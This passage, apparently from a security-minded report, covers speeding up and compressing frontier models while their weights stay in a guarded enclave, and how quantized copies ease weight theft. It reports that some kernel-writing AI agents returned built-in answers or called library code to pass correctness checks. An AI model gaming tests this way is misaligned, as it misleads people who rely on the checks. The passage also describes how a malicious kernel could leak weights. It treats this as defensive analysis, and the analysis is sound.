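Developers can also record shapes from a live service and replay them elsewhere. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) logged the shape and number format of every input as 11 models ran real requests, without storing weights or intermediate values. Most of the 12.4 million logged calls were repeats, and the team selected 582 cases to test with random weights and mostly random inputs. A list of shapes isn't enough to run a model, but it does reveal the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret. Yang and colleagues removed the models' exact identities before publishing their shapes.

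### Speculative decoding

Some techniques gain speed only if the model behaves in a particular way, and random weights don't behave like trained ones. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced the most common of these techniques, speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. The method leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged.

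The chance that a guess is accepted depends on how closely the two models' probabilities match. Suppose the large model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The acceptance rate is the sum of the smaller number in each pair, 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 80 percent.

Let α be the acceptance rate, k the number of guesses per round, and c the time of one draft step divided by the time of one large-model step. *Online Speculative Decoding* (2023) derives the speed-up in two steps. A round takes kc + 1 times as long as an ordinary step. It produces 1 + α + α² + … + α^k tokens on average, because the second guess counts only if the first passed, and so on. Dividing the tokens by the time gives

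speed-up = (1 − α^(k+1)) / ((1 − α)(kc + 1))

With four guesses per round and a draft model that takes a tenth of the time, the results are:

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per round | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 1.65 | 1.18 |
| 60% | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| 80% | 3.36 | 2.40 |

At a 20 percent acceptance rate, speculative decoding makes the server slower. At 80 percent, six guesses would be best according to the formula, though they raise the speed-up only to 2.47.

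An engineer can measure c, the ratio of the draft model's run time to the target model's, with random weights because it depends on the shapes of the two models. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out that only this ratio matters, not the draft model's absolute speed. The acceptance rate, however, has to come from the real model. With vLLM's tiny random weights, both models would give every token nearly the same probability. A test that draws tokens by probability would accept nearly every guess, while a test that always takes the most probable token would accept almost none.

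The real rate can also be found without reading the weights. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) notes that outsiders can estimate it for a commercial service by comparing the outputs of a large and a small model. By its calculations, at a fixed cost per token, an 80 percent rate raises the throughput of Llama 3 70B by 66 percent and doubles that of Llama 3.1 405B. These gains are smaller than the table's 2.40 partly because the paper also accounts for cost.

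A single average acceptance rate can mislead because the rate varies with the text, as *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) stresses. If half of a server's tokens have a 90 percent rate and half have 50 percent, the formula gives a speedup of 1.98 at the 70 percent average, but calculating the time for each half separately gives 1.88. The formula also assumes that each guess passes or fails independently, which may not hold for real text.

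A developer could avoid both problems by recording how many guesses passed in each round. With four guesses per round, there are five possible outcomes, which fit in 3 bits, so a million rounds take 375 KB, within RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour. An engineer outside the enclave could replay the record on a model with random weights, accepting as many guesses in each round as the real model did. The record reveals which passages were easy to predict but almost nothing about the weights.

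Building a better draft model takes more access. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) describes the most popular designs, MTP and Eagle, which raise the acceptance rate by feeding the draft model the large model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes for each token. In Kimi K2 that list has 7,168 entries, or 14 KB per token at 16 bits, so the hidden states for 100 million training tokens would take up 1.4 TB. Hidden states are layer outputs, so they can also reveal weights. The draft model should therefore be trained inside the enclave, and kept there if it imitates the large one well enough to be worth stealing.

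### Balancing the load between experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, how much work each chip gets also depends on the weights. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and the server spreads the experts over many chips. If many tokens need the same expert, its chip falls behind and the others wait.

DeepSeek published a tool for this, the Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB), which copies the busiest experts and spreads out the copies. It is one Python file of about 160 lines (Zhang, 2025, *Code Review*) and takes a table of each expert's estimated load. *EPLB visualization*, a version of its instructions, gives an example layer of eight experts with loads of 90, 132, 40, 61, 104, 165, 39 and 4.

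With one of these experts on each of eight GPUs, the busiest GPU has a load of 165, and the average is 79. If each GPU has room for a second expert, the balancer assigns the eight spare places one at a time, each to the expert with the highest load per copy at that point. The expert with a load of 165 ends up with four copies, and the one with 132 gets three. The balancer then places the copies from heaviest to lightest, each on the least busy GPU with room. The busiest GPU now has a load of about 85, so the layer finishes in roughly half the time. Doubling the number of experts in memory is excessive, though, and the example in NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* adds only 32 copies to 256 experts.

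Kimi K2 has 23,040 experts, so a table of their loads with a 4-byte count for each takes only 92 KB. An enclave could export a fresh table every hour, and engineers could test new balancing methods on it without the model. vLLM's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB)* commonly estimates the loads from a moving average of past traffic anyway.

Random weights and random inputs can't produce this table. Oliaro and colleagues compared three kinds of input to the first router of a Qwen model with 128 experts, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every expert gets the same load and close to 1 when one expert gets everything. Random numbers fed straight into the router gave 0.232, random tokens gave 0.480, and real user requests gave 0.339. Random tokens also overloaded the wrong experts, matching only four of the 16 that were busiest under real requests. DeepSeek's published performance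 profiles simulate perfectly balanced routing, which is suitable for studying kernels and communication but leaves out the imbalance that EPLB is meant to fix.

Average loads don't show the imbalance within each batch, because a batch with a lot of computer code may overload experts that are lightly used on average. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a method that corrects for this during each batch by sending some shared work to less busy chips. It raised throughput by 1.5 to 4.7 percent on models like DeepSeek-V3 and by up to 4.9 percent on DeepSeek V4. These gains are modest but worthwhile across thousands of GPUs. Tuning such a method requires a record of individual batches.

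### What a routing trace reveals

The most detailed record, a routing trace, lists the experts that the router chose for each token in each layer. An engineer could replay it on a model with random weights by making the router follow the list. But the trace is large, because Kimi K2, for example, chooses eight experts in each of 60 layers, or 480 per token. At 9 bits per choice, that takes 540 bytes per token, or 540 MB per million tokens.

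A trace also reveals the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, recorded which experts it selected, and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from those selections. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second model recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens exactly. A simpler program that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1 percent.

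A token can be identified from its trace because the trace can hold far more information than this requires. The model uses four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer, so one token's trace can hold up to 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that it holds at most 206, because the router picks some combinations more often than others. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits.

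They recommend that developers protect routing traces as carefully as the text itself. Corrupting part of the trace reduced the accuracy but didn't eliminate the leak. They tested only short passages, used all 24 layers, trained on traces from the same model, and didn't test whether the method transfers to other models. But an engineer who can send text to the model and record its routing could collect the same kind of training data, so these limits offer little protection against an insider.

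A trace of customers' requests would get around privacy rules like the ones that kept Anthropic's engineers from reading conversations. Engineers can take traces from public text instead, though it may overload different experts than real traffic does. They can also submit a new balancing method as an audited job that replays real traces inside the enclave and returns only the resulting speed. Load tables summed over thousands of requests reveal far less than traces do, but a table for a single short request is nearly a trace, so the export tool should enforce a minimum number of requests.

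### Output lengths

A model with random weights produces gibberish and has no sensible stopping point, so speed tests usually fix the answer length. This can hide a problem with batching. Suppose a server handles four requests together and starts the next four only when all have finished. If the answers are 100, 100, 100 and 1,000 tokens long, the server reserves 4,000 token slots to produce 1,300 tokens and wastes about two-thirds of its capacity. A test that fixed every answer at the average length of 325 tokens would show no waste. Modern servers admit a new request as soon as an old one ends, but they still have to set aside memory for answers of unknown length.

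Each request's arrival time, prompt length and answer length are enough to reproduce the pattern. At 4 bytes per number, a million requests take 12 MB. Oliaro and colleagues built a simulated scheduler that used only the prompt and answer lengths and the server's limits on tokens and memory. They checked what they had recorded from real runs against its predictions of the size of each batch.

Lengths reveal nothing useful about the weights and little about the users, although a developer might still round them because an exact length could help identify a known document. If a faulty kernel makes the real model's answers longer, the service slows down, but replaying the old lengths won't show this.

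### AI agents that write kernels

AI agents now do some of this tuning and, like human engineers, need something to test against. They write a kernel, time it, and revise it, often for hours. KernelBench, an early set of 250 tasks, tests agents on isolated operations with made-up inputs, so it requires no guarded weights.

Results on such tests can look better than they are. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 22 times on one set of KernelBench tasks, but the geometric mean, which a few very large gains affect much less, was 2.7. It also warns that AI models sometimes write kernels that return built-in answers instead of doing the computation. Using new random inputs for every test defeats this cheat, and random inputs are also the easiest to give an agent outside the enclave. *The FM Agent* (2025) made its checks stricter by cutting the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to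 0.0001.

Yang and colleagues tested six agents on the operations they took from Alibaba's services. They scored each kernel by dividing the roofline time, the fastest the hardware allows, by the actual time, and weighted the operations by their share of GPU time. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, reached 10.7 percent of the hardware limit, and no agent beat Alibaba's existing kernels on the typical operation. Some agents passed the correctness checks by calling existing library code instead of writing their own. However, Yang and colleagues' own agent beat the hand-tuned versions of two attention operations when it had a collection of expert notes and example kernels. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may be out of date.

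Speeding up a kernel also doesn't speed up the whole service by as much. Oliaro and colleagues ran five agents for a total of 6,900 agent-hours, and four of them made individual operations 1.6 to 6.6 times faster. In complete models, no agent's kernels gave an average speedup of more than 1.25 times, and language-model serving stayed within 6 percent of its existing speed. Only 22 of 110 attempts to install a full set of winning kernels ran correctly without changes.

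Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on shapes that the isolated tests hadn't covered. A complete model with random weights should expose those if the test uses realistic shapes and batches. A few sets of kernels passed every isolated check and then corrupted the model's output, in one case with NaNs. Catching that corruption requires a trained model, but Oliaro and colleagues used public models, and a developer could do the same for most of the search.

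The winning kernels have to run on the guarded weights, and a kernel reads every value it multiplies. A malicious kernel could hide weights in the low-order digits of its results or leak them through changes to the model's answers. Reviewers therefore have to treat a new kernel like any other code that enters the enclave, including one from an AI agent that nobody suspects of bad intent. They can ignore the thousands of discarded attempts. In Oliaro and colleagues' test, each agent worked on 132 operations, so reviewers would have at most 132 finished kernels to check per agent.

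## Does quantization need direct access, and what copies does it leave?

Faster kernels leave the weights unchanged, but quantization speeds up a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so the chips have less data to hold and fetch. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the page for a trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K2, storing the experts at 4 bits roughly doubled how fast the model generates text. Engineers can do most of this work without seeing the weights, but every successful quantization run writes out another complete model, which is smaller than the original and so easier to steal.

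### Four weights at 4 bits

Four bits can represent 16 values. In the integer format INT4, these are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and the software needs a scale factor to turn them back into weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, give the basic rule:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits, and Δ is the scale factor. Suppose a group contains the weights −0.80, 0.26, 0.06 and 0.21. The largest absolute value is 0.80, and 2³ is 8, so Δ is 0.80/8 = 0.1.

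| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

The four integers take up 16 bits, compared with 64 for the original weights at 16 bits each. The scale factor also takes up space, but many weights can share one. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes Red Hat's 4-bit version of Kimi K2, which quantizes weights in groups of 128. With a 16-bit scale factor for each group, the overhead is an eighth of a bit per weight.

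The effect of an error in a weight depends on the input that the weight multiplies. If the inputs are 1, 1, 10 and 1, the exact weights give 0.27 and the restored ones give 0.70. Nearly all of the difference comes from the third weight, whose error of 0.04 is multiplied by 10. The second weight has the same error but adds only 0.04 to the result.

Recent accelerators can also calculate in 4-bit floating point, or FP4, whose values are closer together near zero: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Its two common versions are MXFP4, which has one scale factor for every 32 weights, and NVFP4, which has one for every 16 (Cim, Kandemir and Topcu, 2026, *Diagnosing FP4 inference*).

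### What AWQ, GPTQ and quantization-aware training read

AWQ, which Lin and colleagues introduced, protects the weights that are multiplied by large inputs. In the example, it would double the third weight and halve its input, which leaves their product unchanged before rounding. The weight becomes 0.12 and rounds to 0.1, and multiplying it by the new input of 5 gives 0.5, close to the correct 0.6. The total is then 0.20, much closer to 0.27 than the earlier 0.70.

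To choose the multipliers, the program runs the model on a small sample of text, called calibration data, and records the average size of each input. The weights alone aren't enough to choose them. Lin and colleagues rounded a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits and measured its perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The original model scored 10.9 and the rounded one 23.5. Keeping the 1 percent of weight channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits lowered the score to 11.4, but keeping the 1 percent with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.4. Random stand-in weights would be of little use here because the pattern of large inputs comes from training.

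GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) makes up for each rounding error by adjusting the weights it hasn't rounded yet. Suppose the weights 0.26 and 0.06 always receive the same input. Rounding each separately to one decimal place gives 0.3 and 0.1, a total of 0.4 instead of 0.32. GPTQ would round 0.06 up to 0.1, subtract the extra 0.04 from the other weight to get 0.22, and round that to 0.2. The total is then 0.3, so the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02.

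Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the program calculates the corrections from a sample of each layer's inputs. Frantar and colleagues took 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens from web text. By loading one layer at a time, they processed a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on a single GPU. At 4 bits, the model's perplexity rose only from 8.34 to 8.37. Plain rounding raised it to 10.54, which is worse than the 10.13 of an uncompressed model with 13 billion parameters.

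The same sample would be too small for a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2. Each token uses only eight of the 384 experts in a layer, so the sample's 262,144 tokens would give each expert about 5,500 on average. An expert has 7,168 inputs, so the program would have fewer examples than unknowns and couldn't work out the corrections reliably. An engineer would have to supply more text, especially text that reaches the rarely used experts.

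Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to rounding while it is still learning. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights. Each training step rounds these weights to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded values, and applies the gradients to the master copy as if no rounding had happened. If a master weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3 and the optimizer lowers it by 0.02, the master becomes 0.24 and the next step uses 0.2. Updates too small to show up in a 4-bit format can therefore accumulate. Moonshot chose quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking because reasoning models write very long answers, and quantizing them after training often makes them much worse.

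| Method | What the program reads | What engineers set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Weights, and layer inputs from a small text sample | Bits per weight, group size, calibration text (the program searches for the strength of the scaling) |
| GPTQ | Weights, and layer inputs from a small text sample | Bits per weight, group size, calibration text, and a small constant that keeps the arithmetic stable |
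| Quantization-aware training | Weights, training data, gradients and the optimizer's data | Which tensors to round, when in training to start, and the learning rate |

### How much quality models lose

Most models lose very little accuracy when quantized to 8 bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes a study by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Quantizing to 8-bit floating point (FP8) caused no measurable loss, while quantizing to 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percent.

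Losses at 4 bits are less uniform. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of evidence on mid-size models, puts the loss from INT4 at 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest recent open models show mostly small drops:

| Model | Comparison | Largest drop on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|
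| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | NVFP4 experts against the original MXFP4 | 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, 1.65 trillion | NVFP4 against FP8 | 0.85 points |
| A.X K2 | NVFP4 against FP8 | 2.5 points |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion | FP8 against 16 bits | At most 0.7 points |

NVIDIA made and tested the 4-bit versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model. Some scores rose after quantization. For example, DeepSeek's model gained 1.76 points on a simulated customer-service test. Rounding the weights is unlikely to improve a model, so much of the increase is probably chance. Most of the DeepSeek scores come from a single run, and on a test of 448 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 88 percent by about 1.5 points. NVIDIA's results therefore rule out a large loss but not a loss of one point.

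The baselines also obscure part of the accuracy lost to quantization. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit experts and has released no higher-precision version, as users noted in the discussion thread *BF16 when?*. NVIDIA's comparison therefore shows the effect of switching between two 4-bit formats, and outsiders can't measure the loss relative to a 16-bit version. The same is true of Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI calls its quantization lossless but reports every benchmark score at 4 bits. NVIDIA labels the baseline for DeepSeek's model FP8, but its catalogue entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the experts as already in FP4.

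*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of a real loss. The average score over 11 tasks fell by 0.76 points, but scores on the two sets of mathematics problems fell by 2.5 and 2.4 points. Multi-step problems may suffer more because one early mistake can make the later steps wrong. These tests used the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant.

Engineers limit the loss of quality by leaving some tensors unquantized. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) reports that quantizing every matrix in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to INT4 raised its perplexity by 7.2 percent, while quantizing only the routed experts raised it by 2.1 percent. The K2 Team found a similar effect at 8 bits. Extending FP8 from the experts to most of the other layers of its 375-billion-parameter model saved less than 2 percent more space and lowered its average score on three benchmarks by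 about 0.9 points. Experts make up nearly all of such a model, so keeping the rest at 16 bits adds little to its size.

The precision of the layers' inputs matters as well as that of the weights. In the K2 Team's test, the average dropped by 0.74 points with both at 4 bits, and the loss disappeared when the inputs were at 8 or 16 bits. *K2-Horizon* explains that the team released the fully 4-bit version anyway because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can multiply in FP4 only if both numbers are in that format.

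Quantization can go below 4 bits. *GSQ* (2026) describes cutting the experts of Kimi-K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, from 4 bits to 2. The 2-bit model scored close to the original on one mathematics test, higher on another and on a coding test, and lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The calibration text leaned towards mathematics and code, which might explain the pattern. The gap on GPQA was much smaller with more varied text and the newer Kimi-K2.6, but the cause is uncertain because the text and the model both changed.

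### Which parts of the work need access

Standard quantization recipes can run through a mediated tool. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* includes a short script for quantizing the model. The engineer specifies the source, the destination and a number format, with one exception that puts the attention layers in FP8. The program then converts the files directly. NVIDIA's conversion of Kimi K3 needed no calibration text. In a weight enclave, the tool would let the engineer choose from approved formats and exceptions, and would always write to the same protected storage.

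Quantization changes the values, so the enclave can't confirm the result by comparing hashes with the original, as it can after resharding. The tool could instead return each tensor's average rounding error. At 4 bytes each, the errors for Kimi K2's 69,120 expert tensors would total 276 KB, which is within RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour. An unusually large error would point to a damaged tensor or a badly chosen scale factor. Like the hash check, this check should run only on whole tensors.

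When a quantized model scores badly, engineers need to find which layers are responsible. Cim and colleagues did this for three models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They quantized one of seven kinds of matrix at a time and kept the other six at 16 bits. Then they quantized the model but restored one kind of matrix in one layer to 16 bits. Each run produced a single perplexity score. The matrices that carry data into and out of the feed-forward network were the most sensitive to quantization, and the attention matrices were much less sensitive.

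Searches like this need many runs but produce little output. For a model with 61 layers and seven kinds of matrix, the search would take 434 runs, and the scores would fit in under 2 KB. Reviewers could approve one program that takes the layer and the kind of matrix as settings, as long as the evaluation text and the scoring formula were fixed.

Engineers can't replace the runs with a table of statistics. Cim and colleagues conclude that extreme inputs are only part of the cause of the sensitivity. The matrices leading out of the feed-forward network were sensitive and had extreme inputs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, their largest input was about 310, while 99.9 percent of inputs were below about 4.3. But the matrices leading into the network were nearly as sensitive, and their inputs were far less extreme.

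Smaller models give limited guidance too. The ranking of the matrices was the same at all three sizes, so a developer can use a small public model to help decide which matrices to examine first. The size of the loss is harder to predict, so the developer still has to run the final tests on its own model. Frantar and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to quantize, while Cim and colleagues found larger models more sensitive. They tested different model families and number formats, so both findings may be right.

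The serving code may also cause a loss of quality. NVIDIA shipped its version of Kimi K3 with a vLLM patch that, among other fixes, corrects a scale in how vLLM handles NVFP4. Engineers can look for this kind of fault by comparing layer outputs inside the enclave, as they do when moving a model to a new chip.

Quantization-aware training needs the most data, but it is part of a training run and can use the same controls. Inventing a new method requires freer access, because researchers have to examine how individual weights and inputs behave. Lin's and Frantar's teams did that work on publicly downloadable models, and a developer's own researchers could do the same.

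### Outbound limits for smaller copies

Each of these methods produces a working model. The table extends the earlier transfer times to the smaller copies. The last column applies RAND's SL4 cap of 5 percent a year, calculated from the 16-bit size.

| Copy of a trillion-parameter model | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 185 days | 20 years |
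| All weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 93 days | 10 years |
| Kimi K2 Thinking as released | 594 GB | 55 days | 6 years |
| All weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 46 days | 5 years |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, smaller conversion | 417 GB | 39 days | 4 years |
| All weights at 2 bits | 250 GB | 23 days | 2.5 years |

The programmer Simon Willison gives the released size of Kimi K2 Thinking and contrasts it with 1.03 TB for Kimi K2. The Thinking release is larger than 500 GB because the scale factors take up space and Moonshot quantized only the mixture-of-experts parts. The smaller conversion is one of several in *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, which the user ubergarm made from that release.

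A cap that looks like 20 years of protection therefore gives five years against a 4-bit copy. To keep the original margin, the developer has to start from the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing:

yearly limit = size of that copy / years of protection

For the theft of a full copy to take 20 years, the cap on outgoing data would have to be 25 GB a year for a 4-bit copy and 12.5 GB for a 2-bit copy. A tighter cap leaves room for fewer output channels. One channel that constantly used RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour would send 3.5 GB a year, so 28 such channels fit under a cap of 100 GB but only seven fit under 25 GB. *Prevent Exfiltration*, the part of the SL5 draft that covers this, bases the limit on "model size" and the developer's expected attackers. The draft would be clearer if it specified the size of the smallest usable copy.

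Never making a 4-bit version doesn't solve the problem, because an intruder who can run code on the machines that hold the weights could make one there. Frantar and colleagues needed only one GPU to quantize a model with 175 billion parameters. RAND advises developers to assume that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their real size, which covers both 4-bit and 2-bit copies. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed well beyond what serving a model allows, so a tenth is the largest size a developer can justify assuming.

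Smaller copies also need less hardware. NVIDIA ran its 4-bit version of Kimi K3 on eight GPUs. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a community version with 2.5-bit experts, runs on one server with eight H200s, an earlier generation of GPU. Quantization therefore makes a stolen model easier to use as well as easier to move.

A thief also doesn't need the weights at their original precision to continue training them. Moonshot's page for Kimi K2 Thinking points users to software that unpacks the 4-bit weights into an 8-bit or 16-bit format. Ordinary training software accepts the unpacked weights, although unpacking doesn't restore the digits lost in rounding. Guarding the 32-bit master copy more strictly than the 4-bit version on the serving machines would therefore add little protection.

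### Keeping track of every format

A single public model can have many versions. Kimi K3 has Moonshot's original, NVIDIA's NVFP4 version, AMD's version and the 2.5-bit version, and ubergarm's page for Kimi K2 Thinking lists conversions from 544 GiB to 388 GiB. A company that serves a model on three kinds of chip, with an 8-bit and a 4-bit version for each, has six copies besides the master. If it updates the model monthly and deletes nothing, it has 84 copies after a year, including the masters.

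Scanning storage for the hashes of the original weight files won't find every copy of a model. The conversion of Kimi K3 in *Kimi-K3 GGUF* rearranged the bytes of the experts without changing any weights, so the new files have different hashes from Moonshot's. The scan would miss these files and every quantized copy. A security team that relies on hashes needs one for each file in each format.

A copy is easiest to record when it is made. If the quantization tool and the checkpoint converter are the only programs in the enclave with permission to write weights, each can add an entry to a central inventory. The entry would list the hash of the source, the format and settings, the hash of every new file, the storage location and a deletion date. A regular scan could then flag any large file missing from the inventory, whatever its format, including copies made by a forgotten script or a thief.

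Experiments can run without leaving copies of the weights. Cim and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded them in memory during each run. If each of the 434 runs in the earlier example had saved a 500 GB model, the search would have left 217 TB of working copies in storage. A developer could require all searches to round in memory and let the tool save a model only after that model passes its quality tests.

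Old quantized versions are also cheap to replace. If GPTQ's running time is proportional to the number of weights, quantizing a trillion parameters would take about 24 GPU-hours, or roughly $50 at $2 an hour. A mixture-of-experts model would need extra calibration text, which would raise the cost, but probably not enough to justify keeping a half-terabyte copy that no server uses. Versions from quantization-aware training are also easy to recreate, because applying the rounding rule to the same master copy always gives the same 4-bit weights.

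## What access does distilling a frontier model into a smaller one need?

Quantization makes a model smaller but keeps every parameter. Developers use distillation to get a model with far fewer parameters. A new model, the student, learns to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights and often its own architecture. The training program needs only what the teacher computes for each piece of text, so an engineer can distil a model without reading its weights. But the teacher's outputs can take up more space than the teacher itself, and a typical student is small enough to steal in a day or two.

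### The loss on probabilities

In ordinary training, the text supplies one right answer for each position. A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and only three next tokens are plausible:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 |
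| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The usual loss compares the two columns:

loss = −Σ q(a) × log π(a)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, π(a) is the student's, and Σ sums over the vocabulary. In the example the loss is 0.743. A student that matched the teacher exactly would still have a loss of 0.375, because the teacher spreads its probability over more than one token. The remaining 0.368 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student is from the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that training can reduce only this part. The teacher's probabilities also carry more information than the text does. If the student trains on the word "Canberra" alone, "Sydney" and "bicycle" count as equally wrong, but the teacher's probabilities show that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable guess.

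Training programs often mix this loss with the ordinary one. The formula in the documentation of MaxText, a training library for Google's JAX software, is

L = α × KL × T² + (1 − α) × CE + β × feature loss

CE is the ordinary loss on the real next token, and α sets the balance between it and the loss on the teacher's probabilities. T is a temperature that flattens the teacher's and student's probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The optional feature loss compares the two models' internal activations. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, trained 1.9-billion-parameter students from scratch and got the best result with α fixed at 0.9. The average benchmark score rose by 3.6 percent over ordinary training, compared with 1.6 percent when they used the teacher's probabilities alone.

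### Text, scores and joint training

The simplest distillation uses only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and the student trains on the answers as if people had written them. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) does this with two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, as teachers, without using their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning. Outsiders can do the same through a public service, and this practice has made distillation increasingly divisive, according to Wright (2026) in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*. The developer can ban outsiders' accounts and withhold the model's probabilities, but its own engineers don't face these obstacles.

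A student that learns only from the teacher's answers sees only the situations that the teacher gets into. After an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no example to follow. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers and the teacher score them. For each token the student wrote, the program computes

penalty = log π(token) − log q(token)

If the student had written "Sydney" in the example, the penalty would be log 0.40 − log 0.08, or 1.61. For "Canberra" it would be −0.59, which is a reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows a small model answering a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began each mistake in the reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the steps before it.

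On-policy distillation also takes little compute. Alibaba's Qwen team compared two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6 percent. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised it to 74.4 percent. As Song and Zheng note, the comparison leaves out the compute needed to build the teacher.

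A single penalty per token doesn't show the student what it should have written. It lowers the probability of "Sydney" and raises the other tokens' probabilities in proportion to their current values. If the student gave "Canberra" almost no chance, it would learn very little about the right answer, so some developers use the teacher's whole list of probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that single-token estimates are noisy and often make training unstable, so DeepSeek's engineers compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

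Teacher and student can also train at the same time. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta said in 2025 that it had "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick from Behemoth, a larger model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training when Maverick came out. Peng and colleagues found that a developer can avoid running the teacher again later by saving its probabilities during its own training, though students gained less from these than from a finished teacher's probabilities.

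### Using the teacher through a narrow interface

In the first two terms of MaxText's formula, the teacher contributes only its probabilities. The program runs the teacher forward and calculates gradients only for the student. Thinking Machines Lab's code calls a function in Tinker, the lab's training service, that takes a text and returns the log-probability the teacher assigns to each token. A weight enclave could offer this function as a mediated tool, and the engineer would write the rest of the program without any access to the teacher.

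Separating the teacher from the student this way can also be good engineering. *Delta Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method with two teachers, which would not fit on the same GPUs as the student. Each teacher therefore ran as a separate service on its own GPUs, and the student's program sent it text and received scores.

The loss function should run on the student's side of the interface. A user-written loss can return pieces of the teacher's weights, as RAND warns, only if its code can reach the teacher. If the teacher's service accepts text and returns numbers in a fixed format, the engineer can change the loss freely.

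Some methods need more than this interface can return. *OPRD* (2026) matches the hidden states of the teacher and student at all 28 layers, and MaxText's feature loss uses each layer's attention outputs. Layer outputs can reveal the weights, as in parity testing, so a tool that exported those outputs would be close to raw access. These methods can still run as audited jobs that return only the loss curve and the student's test scores.

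### The volume of the teacher's outputs

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, a model outputs 400 KB of probabilities for every token of text. Five million tokens, the length of a few dozen long novels, produce 2 TB, the same size as the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. Training sets are much larger. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calculates that the full outputs for 2 trillion tokens of web text would take about 260 petabytes, even with a small vocabulary of 32,168.

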